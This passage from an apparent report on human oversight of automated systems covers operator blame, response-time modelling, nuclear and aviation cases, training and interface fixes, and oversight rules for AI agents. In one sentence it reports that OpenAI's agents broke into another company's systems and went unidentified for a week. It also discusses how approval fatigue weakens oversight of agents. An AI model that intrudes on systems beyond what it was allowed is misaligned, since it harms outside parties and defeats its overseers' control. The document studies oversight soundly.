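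The evidence is thin. CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the other news accounts repeat its reporting, so they don't confirm it independently. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii where the intelligence originated did not respond to CNN's questions. It is also unclear how officials found the error. If they found it by a routine check, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if someone just happened to ask the right question, the next faulty report might not be caught.

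When a shift supervisor reads "wall damage suspected in vessel A", the label should show whether the technician found the damage or the software inferred it. Otherwise, the supervisor will give the software's inference the same weight as a colleague's inspection.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

After an accident, investigators, courts and the public may look for a person to hold responsible, and the operator is often the nearest one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", an idea she introduced in 2016 and developed in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

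Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. She argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on human error and paid too little attention to how the design had shaped what people could see and do. Because she studies how people assign responsibility after selected accidents, her work can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed, or how expecting blame changes what they do beforehand.

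The cases above do not all fit Elish's description. The NTSB criticised Enbridge's control-room staff but attributed the long, undetected release to "pervasive organizational failures", including poor training. Central Command blamed the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The 2026 case is a closer fit because press accounts focus on one analyst. However, the analyst chose to use the chatbot and had more control than Elish's term usually implies.

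Expected blame could push an operator toward either stopping a machine or letting it run. In the earlier compressor example, a wreck would cost the company 20 times as much as a needless stop, so the operator should stop the compressor even though the system is probably right. Suppose the operator expects a wreck to hurt their own career only five times as much as a needless stop, because management approved the system and nobody will blame them for trusting it. Letting the compressor run would then be better for the operator, but it would cost the company an average of $75,000 more each time than stopping.

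Operators will override the system too readily if their plant treats them as the last line of defence, where missing a disaster would end a career and an unnecessary shutdown would only annoy the production manager. A junior technician, by contrast, may find it safest to say nothing, because colleagues are more likely to remember a false warning than a failure to warn.

Research on medical liability gives a rough idea of how outsiders assign blame. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose decisions had led to harm. When an AI system had recommended standard treatment, people judged doctors who accepted its advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and kept to standard care were not judged more leniently than those who accepted it. If people judge operators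 the same way, keeping to the plan against the system's advice may protect operators from blame less than they expect. Plant managers and regulators may judge differently because they know more about the work than the public does.

Having to answer for their decisions can make people more careful. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Expecting to justify how fast they responded or how well they steered did not reduce these errors. A manager who questions operators only about lost production is therefore unlikely to make them check the controller more carefully.

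## How much time operators have, and how much they need

A crew can correctly judge a departure from the plan and still act too late. Time available is how long the crew has before harm becomes unavoidable, and time required is how long they take to notice the departure, diagnose it, consult, decide and act. The crew succeeds only if the time required is shorter than the time available.

### Where eight minutes go

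Suppose again that the gas plant's controller acts on a bad sensor reading at 03:10 and that the diverted gas will overload vessel B at 03:30. The crew have 20 minutes to respond, and a typical response might take eight.

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | The operator reads the controller's message | 1 |
| **Diagnosing** | The operator compares the two wall sensors, and the technician measures the wall | 4 |
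| **Consulting** | The operator tells the shift supervisor | 1 |
| **Deciding** | The supervisor agrees to return to the plan | 0.5 |
| **Acting** | The operator reopens the valve to vessel A and checks the flow | 1.5 |

Diagnosis takes half of the time, even though the controller's message named the suspect sensor. If the controller had sent no message, noticing would be the longest step. A crew that checked the flow every 20 minutes would take 10 minutes on average to notice, and would finish at about 03:27.

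The deadline can also be earlier than it looks. If the pressure in vessel B keeps rising for two minutes after the operator reopens the valve, the crew has 18 minutes to act instead of 20, and acting at 03:29 is too late.

### The chance of being too late

Eight minutes is only a typical figure, and some crews will take much longer. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) explains that NRC analysts allow for this by treating both the time available and the time required as uncertain, then calculating the chance that operators need more time than they have.

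For the time required, they need a distribution. Chang reports that a lognormal distribution generally fits the response times of nuclear crews better than the alternatives. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so most crews finish fairly close to the median and a few take very long. If the median is m, the spread is σ and the time available is t, the chance of being too late is

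1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Assume a median of 8 minutes and a spread of 0.6 for the gas plant. With 20 minutes available, ln(20/8)/0.6 is about 1.53, and about 6% of responses come too late.

| Minutes available for the response | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 32 | 1% |

If the median response takes eight minutes and the crew has ten, more than a third of responses would miss the deadline. To reduce that share to 1%, the crew would need 32 minutes, four times the median.

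If the operator spends four of the 20 minutes phoning the plant manager, the chance of being late doubles from 6% to 12%, as the 16-minute row shows. The call may still be worth making if the manager helps the crew avoid a wrong decision, which the NRC's method counts separately from a late one. Suppose the crew would decide wrongly 15% of the time without the call. They would then be right and in time in about 80% of cases. With the call, they would have to cut wrong decisions to about 9% to do as well. A manager who hears two sentences over the phone at night may not improve the decision that much. If the supervisor makes the call while the operator keeps diagnosing, the crew loses much less time.

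The spread of 0.6 is an assumption and may be too low. Analysts often describe spread by an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. In the example it is about 2.7, so one crew in 20 takes longer than 21 minutes. According to Chang, response times vary most for control-room actions that take less than about 20 minutes, and the error factor reached six in one set of nuclear experiments. He considers two a reasonable bound for long actions. If the median stays at eight minutes and crews have 20 minutes to respond, 1.5% of responses would be late with an error factor of two and 20% with an error factor of six.

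The data may exaggerate the spread, because they include crews that first made a mistake, such as opening the wrong procedure, and then recovered. There is also little data on work outside the control room, so the technician's trip to the vessel is probably the least certain part of the estimate.

*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (2024) warns that a single figure for the time required can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. The time available is also uncertain. If it has a median of 20 minutes and a spread of 0.3, the share of late responses in the example rises from 6% to about 9%. Chang found little information about how uncertain the time available usually is, and suggests using a fixed value for now. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and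 Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop where the NRC asked specialists how to estimate both times. The workshop collected advice and cautions but no numbers.

Some crews never begin to respond because they miss the signal. In a training scenario that Chang describes, one of 14 nuclear crews failed to establish that a cooling-water pump had tripped. The alarm panel had been dark beforehand and nothing should have made the alarm hard to see, but no procedure required the crew to look for it. An unexpected message from an autonomous controller could easily arrive in similar conditions.

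### When nuclear plants may count on an operator

Designers of nuclear plants have to decide which safety actions to leave to operators. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that the 1984 edition of an American standard, ANS-58.8, gave them simple timing rules. If an accident left operators enough time to start a safety system, with a margin, designers could rely on them to do it. Otherwise, the system had to start automatically.

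The next edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set separate intervals for diagnosing the event and for carrying out the action. These were minimum times for design calculations, and operators were expected to be faster in practice. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), reaffirms the 2019 text. It also covers how a plant should validate, track and document its time limits, which matters because a new valve or a smaller crew can make an old estimate wrong. Germany has a simpler rule that automatic systems must be able to control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action.

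The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) applies a similar comparison to work outside the control room after a fire. The plant first calculates the time available. It then has a randomly chosen crew demonstrate the job, from detecting the fire to confirming that the action worked, and times each part. Managers should not make the test easier by laying out tools beforehand or freeing a valve handwheel that is usually stiff.

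An action is feasible if the crew finish it within the time available. To call it reliable, the plant must also show that the crew would have time to spare. A demonstration leaves out smoke, injuries, locked doors and broken radios, and other crews may be slower.

The NRC asked six experts how much time operators need beyond what an action takes in a demonstration. In one example, a fire could open a reactor's relief valves unless someone pulled the right fuses. Pulling them took nine minutes in a demonstration, and the plant had 20. The experts' first estimates of the extra time ranged from one minute to 30. After they compared their reasons, the range narrowed to between nine and 18 minutes. Most of them settled on roughly doubling the demonstrated time, for a total of about 18 of the 20 minutes available.

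The agreement may come from better reasoning, or just from people's tendency to converge in meetings. The NRC included the factor of two as an illustration and does not require it. If the demonstrated time is close to the median and the spread is 0.6, even allowing twice that time would still leave 12% of crews too late.

### Response times for alarms in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants usually set a separate time limit for each alarm. The main standards are ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation revised in 2016, and its international counterpart IEC 62682, revised in 2022. Both define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, the plant works out what the operator should do, what happens if nobody does it, and how long the operator has. A signal should not be an alarm if the operator can do nothing useful about it,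 and the plant needs an automatic safeguard when a person would not have time to act.

The time limit also helps set the alarm's priority. One widely used scheme puts alarms that allow less than three minutes in the most urgent class, followed by those that allow three to 10 minutes and those that allow 10 to 30.

Safety analysts in these industries commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to about one alarm in 10, and they assume a rate this low only if the operator has enough time, often at least 10 minutes. At the gas plant, late responses alone would amount to more than half of that failure rate, even if operators had 20 minutes.

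These rules work best when a reading crosses a limit that someone has studied in advance. If a departure from the plan doesn't set off an alarm, there may be no estimate of how long the operator has to respond.

### Forty seconds in air traffic control

In 1991, the FAA was developing software that would propose a manoeuvre to the controller when it predicted that two aircraft would come too close. The software had to allow for the controller's response time, because an airliner at 480 knots covers more than five nautical miles in 40 seconds. A turn that would keep two aircraft apart if made immediately might no longer do so by the time the pilot received the instruction.

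*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) measured the delay with fully qualified controllers from Fort Worth, who handled simulated traffic from their own sectors. In the first week, three controllers were free to use or ignore the advice, and they followed it only 16 times in 16 hours. They tended to resolve the conflict themselves and look at the advice afterwards if they had time.

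That gave too few measurements, so in the second week the researchers told three other controllers to read each proposal aloud and say whether it would work. The controllers judged 125 proposals and rejected 35. The researchers could time 85 of the acceptances, which took 12.7 seconds on average and ranged from 4 to 30.5 seconds.

| Response | Average (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
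| **Controller accepts the proposal** | 12.7 | 26 |
| **Pilot receives and acknowledges the instruction** | 10.9 | 22.5 |
| **Both together** | 23.6 | 40 |

The pilots' figures came from an earlier study of recorded radio traffic. Cardosi and colleagues recommended 40 seconds as the upper limit for the whole delay. Adding the 95th percentiles for controllers and pilots would have given 48.5 seconds, but a slow controller and a slow pilot seldom coincide if their delays are independent. Delays in a plant may not be independent, because a confusing reading can slow down the operator and the supervisor at the same time. A very long total delay is then more likely than it would be if the two delays were independent.

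The controllers knew that advice was coming and had been told to read it, so they probably noticed it sooner than they would at work. The times also cover only accepted proposals. A controller who rejects a proposal still has to find another solution, and the study did not measure how long that takes.

### Why drivers' seconds do not carry over

Much of the research on taking over from automation concerns cars. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, although the averages for different groups and situations ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, and holding a phone or tablet slowed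 them down.

These figures would be a misleading standard for control rooms. Researchers usually stop timing when the driver first brakes or steers, which doesn't show whether the response was right. The driver can also see the hazard through the windscreen and has practised braking and steering for years, whereas a plant operator often cannot see the problem. The operator may have to compare several trends, wait for a technician to reach a vessel and get a supervisor's approval, and the process may then take minutes to show whether the action worked. Timing only the operator's first action would leave out most of this work.

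The effect of urgency may carry over, though. The lognormal example assumes that a crew works at the same pace whether it has 10 minutes or 20. Real crews probably hurry when they know time is short, so fewer than 35% might miss a 10-minute deadline. But they may hurry by skipping the check that would have shown which sensor was wrong, and then some responses would be mistaken instead of late.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

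Approval of a new aircraft also depends on assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. The NTSB examined those assumptions in September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes in which MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it immediately by pulling back on the control column and using the trim switch on the control wheel. It had also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would switch off the motor that moves the horizontal tail, as they had learned to do for other trim faults.

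Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the crashes, that fault also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as a false stall warning that shook the control column and was harder to ignore than the other alerts. The airline crews therefore had several problems to recognise at once, rather than the one that Boeing's test pilots faced.

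The NTSB compared Boeing's assumption with how the crews responded on three flights. Two of the flights crashed. On the third, flown the day before the first crash in the same aircraft, a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts and indications from a fault would affect the pilots' response.

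The surviving crew showed that pilots could deal with the fault without responding as Boeing had assumed. They switched off the trim motor only after the software had pushed the nose down several times.

According to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing had recorded that pilots in simulator tests typically reacted in about four seconds, and that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. Ten seconds is 2.5 times the typical reaction time, the same ratio as 20 minutes to eight at the gas plant. If pilots' reaction times had the same spread of 0.6, about 6% would have been longer than 10 seconds even without the extra alerts. This calculation illustrates why a typical reaction time is a poor basis for judging a hazard that can destroy an aircraft, but it is not an estimate of the real risk.

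The correct action can also fail if it comes late. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the trim motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Acting too early

A crew under time pressure can also act before they know what is wrong. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, causing heavy vibration and a smell of burning. The pilots throttled back the right engine within about 20 seconds. The vibration and smell happened to decrease, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis, and they then shut down the healthy engine. The damaged one failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near Kegworth. British investigators concluded that the pilots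 had reacted prematurely, before taking in the engine instrument readings. Either engine could have kept the aircraft flying long enough for the pilots to read the instruments.

Acting early does the most harm when the action is hard to undo or removes evidence. If the gas plant's operator reopens the valve to vessel A before the technician has measured its wall, and the vessel really is failing, the gas may do damage that closing the valve again will not repair.

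Some of the fire procedures that the NRC discusses require preventive action as soon as someone locates the fire, before it affects the equipment. The experts thought that real crews might hold back until they were sure the fire was serious enough. Waiting would avoid some unnecessary work, but it could use up the time available for prevention.

An operator who has time left can wait for better evidence before deciding whether to override the system, and the lognormal example can help estimate what the delay costs. In the earlier calculation, the system was right in 92% of disagreements, mistaken deference cost $500,000, and an independent check was worth up to $35,000. If waiting for the check makes 12% of the resulting overrides too late, its value falls by only about $5,000, because a late override does harm only when the system was wrong. The check is still well worth having. If nearly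 all the overrides would come too late, even a very accurate check would be worthless.

### When a hold buys time

Chang points out that operators' actions can change the time available. In a nuclear plant, for example, adjusting feedwater flow changes how quickly the water in a steam generator reaches a dangerous level. A hold is an action that slows or pauses the process without committing the crew to either explanation.

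Suppose vessel B can take another 10 bar of pressure at 03:10 and the diversion raises the pressure by 0.5 bar a minute, so the deadline is 03:30. At 03:12, with 9 bar left, the operator reduces the gas entering the plant so that the pressure rises half as fast. The remaining margin now lasts 36 minutes, and the deadline moves to 03:48. If the crew still need a median of eight minutes after that, fewer than 1% of responses come too late. If they also phone the manager for four minutes, they miss the deadline about 1% of the time.

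Reducing the incoming gas lowers production somewhat, but it is reasonably safe whether the vessel or the sensor is at fault. Sending half of the diverted gas back to vessel A would also slow the rise in vessel B. This partial reversal is a good choice if vessel A can safely take half of its normal flow, but not if any gas at all could make a damaged wall worse. Before trying it, the operator should therefore consider what would happen if the controller is right.

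Some holds last only a short time, and repeating them takes up much of the time they are supposed to give operators for diagnosis. On the 737 MAX, the trim switch interrupted MCAS, but the software could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The captain of the first aircraft that crashed kept it flying by countering MCAS more than 20 times while trying to find the cause. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

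A time limit can make stopping the default. Enbridge, for example, requires a pipeline crew to stop pumping if they cannot explain a problem within 10 minutes. The crew must stop even without proof of a leak, as long as they have not ruled one out. Such a rule suits only processes that people can stop safely, which excludes an aircraft in flight and some chemical reactions.

### AI agents that act faster than people can read

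An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands or using other software, can leave its user even less time than a plant's controller leaves an operator. Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds and the user needs 20 seconds to read and judge each one. The user falls 15 seconds further behind with every action. After 40 actions, which take just over three minutes, the user still has 10 minutes of reading left, and any of the unread actions may already have done harm.

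Sometimes people don't notice what an autonomous system has done until long afterwards. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI took about a week to identify its agents as the likely attackers.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has the best data on when users interrupt agents, drawn from the use of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action in advance or let the agent run and stop it if they see a problem.

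| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions in which the agent runs without approval of each action** | About 20% | More than 40% |
| **Turns in which the user interrupts the agent** | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users gave an agent more freedom than new users did, but they also stopped it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. New users have less reason to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. However, the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and users who stay with a tool may have differed from the others from the start.

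The agents are also working alone for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. A person who watches for that long with little to do is likely to lose track of what the agent is doing.

When a system asks for approval before every action, users can take as long as they want to decide, but they may not use that time. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so we can't tell from this figure how often people approved without reading. But it does mean that a user who approves everything will usually be right, and operators learn to stop checking a reliable system for the same reason.

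Anthropic found that users most often interrupted an agent to correct it or give it missing information, which accounted for about a third of cases. In about a sixth, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption therefore does not always mean that the user has caught a dangerous action. The company did not measure how often an interruption came in time to prevent harm, or how often the agent had been right and the user wrong. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their files, but someone supervising an agent that sends payments or moves valves may have to interrupt before it acts, because the action may be irreversible.

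## Training, interfaces and rules meant to correct the response

A plant can train its operators differently, redesign their screens, or change who may stop the process and who may restart it. Any of these may make operators more suspicious of an autonomous system, which is fairly easy, but helping them tell when the system is wrong is harder. Most trials can't separate the two effects, because they measure how often people followed wrong advice but not how often they rejected correct advice.

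### Training with an aid that fails

A trainer can tell operators that a system sometimes fails, or let them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two methods in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with 24 engineering students and the simulated life-support system from the experiments on wrong diagnoses. The researchers warned all the students that the automated aid could fail. For half of them, the aid failed to report two of ten faults during training. These students had to log every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute session.

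In the test that followed, the aid announced nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth and the thirteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault** | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| **Students who overlooked the first missed fault** | 80% | 18% |
| **Students who overlooked the second missed fault** | 22% | 18% |

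The training helped students notice faults because they kept looking at the process while the aid was silent. The other group learned much the same lesson from the first missed fault in the test, but in a real plant a missed fault could cause damage. Each percentage is based on only about ten students, so the exact figures are imprecise.

The training did not help students judge the aid's diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong one, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the process more often while the aid reported no fault. Students seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed. A gas plant that drills its operators only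 on a silent controller may therefore leave them unprepared for one that reports a false reason.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the combined result of what appears to be the second life-support experiment. Of the students who had met an early wrong diagnosis, 4.5% followed a later wrong one, compared with 20.4% of the others, although the researchers had warned everyone to check each diagnosis. In the longer sessions, the extra checking after an early wrong diagnosis did not take significantly more time.

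The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with these results, since failures during training made the error rarer but did not eliminate it.

Neither experiment's published results show how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, and even a small increase in such rejections could outweigh the benefit of training. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong. If training cuts the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow from 20.4% to 4.5%, it prevents about 1.6 errors. If it also makes operators reject one more of every 100 correct recommendations, it adds about ten wrongful overrides. The training is then worthwhile only if wrongly following the system does more than about six times as much harm as wrongly overriding it.

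Training that targets only automation bias may also miss the more common error. In the aircraft-identification study by Kahn and colleagues, both the cadets and the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but they were not clearly more willing to accept correct advice. However, the study did not test a training course.

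### Warnings about errors and responsibility

A written warning costs much less than a simulator session. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested one with 93 people, mostly psychology students. Participants used a recruitment dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one.

Some participants read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all relevant information. Others read that data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group read only basic instructions.

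For the first job, the participants who had read about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. But they did not choose significantly better. On average, they picked 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for the first job, compared with 4.10 in the control group. For the second job, they picked 4.39, compared with 4.46. They still rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. The abstract recommends warnings as a way to improve decisions, but the number of suitable applicants picked doesn't support that.

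The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group averaged more than four out of five. People who checked more tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful in general. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. In the 2000 experiment, by contrast, students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their accuracy. The results may differ because a paragraph about the law is less vivid than the prospect of an interview.

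People also don't always do what they know they should. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recalls that pilots in the cockpit research shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Asking operators to write down their own view before they see the system's message could stop it from shaping how they read the evidence. At the gas plant, the screen could show the change in flow and the readings from both wall sensors, then prompt the operator to enter what might be wrong before it showed the controller's explanation. The operator would then be more likely to notice that the sensors disagreed.

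In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three checks with 199 people who used an AI system's advice to make meals healthier. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, ask for it, or wait for it to appear. They relied less on wrong advice with these checks than when the advice and an explanation appeared straight away. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a plant that introduces such checks should expect complaints and attempts to get round them.

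Recording a judgement first doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues recorded their own estimates first but still sometimes gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. An operator who had written down a diagnosis a minute earlier might hold to it more firmly. That would help when the diagnosis was right, but it could also make the operator reject good advice.

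The check also takes time. In the earlier example, where the crew needed a median of eight minutes and had 20, a one-minute check would raise the share of late responses from about 6% to 7%. If the crew had only ten minutes, the share would rise from 35% to 42%. Stein recommends independent first judgements only for safety-significant findings, where the harm from an undetected error would justify the extra work. He is writing about document reviews that may take months, so a control room would have to be even more selective.

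### The effort of making a correction

An operator who thinks the system is wrong may still let its action stand if reversing it takes a lot of work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's reading of the table. They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

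Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right ones. The group that had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correction takes extra effort. That is accurate, but the effort also prevented wrongful corrections. A plant that requires a form before each override should likewise expect fewer correct overrides and fewer mistaken ones. If the controller is nearly always right, the form may prevent more errors than it causes, but one of the errors it causes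 could be serious enough to wreck a vessel.

Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should flag errors and another should correct them, so that flagging takes no more effort than accepting. In a control room, the operator could pause a diversion with a single command and leave an engineer to work out the right valve setting. This would make it easier to act on a doubt, but the operator would probably pause more good diversions too. The design therefore suits processes that can be paused safely and with little disruption.

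Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer errors. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so scepticism was bound to help. The same attitude could make an operator less accurate with a system that is right 99% of the time. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

For the online workers, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. In the life-support experiments, an early failure made students check more carefully, but they could tell when a repair was wrong because the alarm stayed red. The online workers apparently got no such feedback. A drill may therefore teach operators very little if nobody tells them afterwards what they missed.

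The experiment also shows a limit to checking procedures. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the accounting rules. Similarly, an operator who doesn't know how a failing vessel behaves won't recognise a wrong diagnosis just because the screen displays a prompt to check it again.

### Who may stop the process, and who may restart it

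Stop authority lets the person who sees a danger act without first persuading a superior. US rules adopted in 2013 require offshore oil and gas companies to let anyone on a facility, without fear of reprisal, stop work that creates an imminent danger. One named person with ultimate authority on the facility decides when the work may resume.

Most of the evidence on stop authority, the right to halt an operation, comes from accidents, because a controlled trial would be hard to run. At Marshall, the pipeline operator had this authority but still deferred to his colleagues. Granting it in writing is probably not enough unless junior staff see colleagues use it without being penalized when a concern turns out to be unfounded.

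A plant could also let either the operator or the autonomous system stop the process, while requiring two people to approve a restart. Suppose again that the system is right 99% of the time and the operator 90%, with independent errors. When a stop is needed, both would miss it in only 0.1% of cases. When the process should keep running, at least one would stop it needlessly in about 11% of cases. That may be acceptable if a stop idles the plant for an hour, but not if restarting takes a week.

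A fixed rule on whom to follow, like the one that puts collision-avoidance advisories ahead of air traffic controllers' instructions, means operators don't have to decide during the emergency. But they will also follow the system when it is wrong, so a plant should give a system precedence only for hazards on which it has tested the system thoroughly.

### Independent advisers and drills with a wrong system

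An adviser can help the crew judge the system, provided the adviser has their own evidence. The leak-detection analyst at Marshall had technical expertise but was interpreting the same alarms as everyone else. A plant would probably gain more from sending its adviser a reading from a separate instrument than another copy of the operator's screen.

Drills in which the system is wrong let a plant find out whether its crews would notice the error. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then telling the screener which ones were false. An operator in a live plant might respond to a planted error by moving a real valve, so planted errors should be confined to a simulator or to advice that cannot affect the process.

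Bye (2026) works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies human performance in nuclear control rooms. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, he suggests that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they would have to stay alert. He calls this a "wild idea" and has not tested it.

Planting errors in a system's advice has a serious drawback. If the errors reduced the system's accuracy from 99% to 90%, an operator who is also right 90% of the time would have no reason to favour the system in a disagreement, and would probably reject more of its advice, including much that was right. Revealing the planted errors afterwards would help the operator learn how often the real system fails, but the operator still wouldn't know, while deciding, whether a strange recommendation was a test.

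### European, Singaporean and nuclear rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits and remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't mention the opposite tendency to reject a system that is right.

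The high-risk category includes AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that only optimises production may fall outside it. The list does not include refineries or air traffic control, and the Act exempts systems built solely for military use. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

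A provider could meet Article 14's awareness duty with a warning in the manual, but the recruitment experiment suggests that a warning may increase checking without improving decisions. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". An operator who can't tell why a controller acted has little basis for deciding whether to stop it, even with the power to do so that Article 14 requires.

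Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, particularly critical or irreversible ones. When a step needs approval, the system has to recommend a departure from the plan before making it, instead of reporting it afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents, notes that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control."

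Approval steps are only useful if people consider each request, and users who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests. Operators will probably pay more attention to each request if a plant requires approval only for a few consequential actions instead of every valve adjustment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers, instead of just checking that an approval button exists.

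Nuclear guidance covers in more detail how to divide work between people and machines. As Stein describes it, the NRC's NUREG-0711 calls for explicitly justifying each decision to automate, evaluating the monitoring left to people, and demonstrating that operators can take over when the automation fails. Its companion, NUREG-0700, covers displays. The IAEA's 2025 guidance on AI addresses explainability and recommends matching safeguards to the level of risk.

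Stein looks for gaps in this guidance as it applies to regulators who use AI to review safety documents, a much slower job than running a plant. At least one gap probably matters in control rooms too. Tests made when a system enters service don't show how carefully people will check it after two years of reliable operation. He suggests tracking how often reviewers accept or change the AI's output, planting errors as blind tests, and having staff regularly work without AI.

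Bye expects safety requirements for nuclear plants to stay the same whatever technology they use. He contrasts an AI system that is right 94% of the time, which may be good enough elsewhere, with nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million. By that standard, a crew can't catch enough errors to make up for a system that makes many. If a system is wrong 6% of the time and the crew catches 95% of its errors, about three errors in every 1,000 decisions still get through.

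### Whether overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers currently design AI agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. They write that users must divide their attention between pursuing their own goal, approving the agent's actions and judging whether each step is safe, while the agent produces plans and records faster than anyone can review them. They add that tired users start approving requests without reading them.

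The second part of the argument is that, because the agent does the work, its user gets less practice at the task and gradually loses the knowledge needed to catch a mistake. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to AI agents. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire that knowledge.

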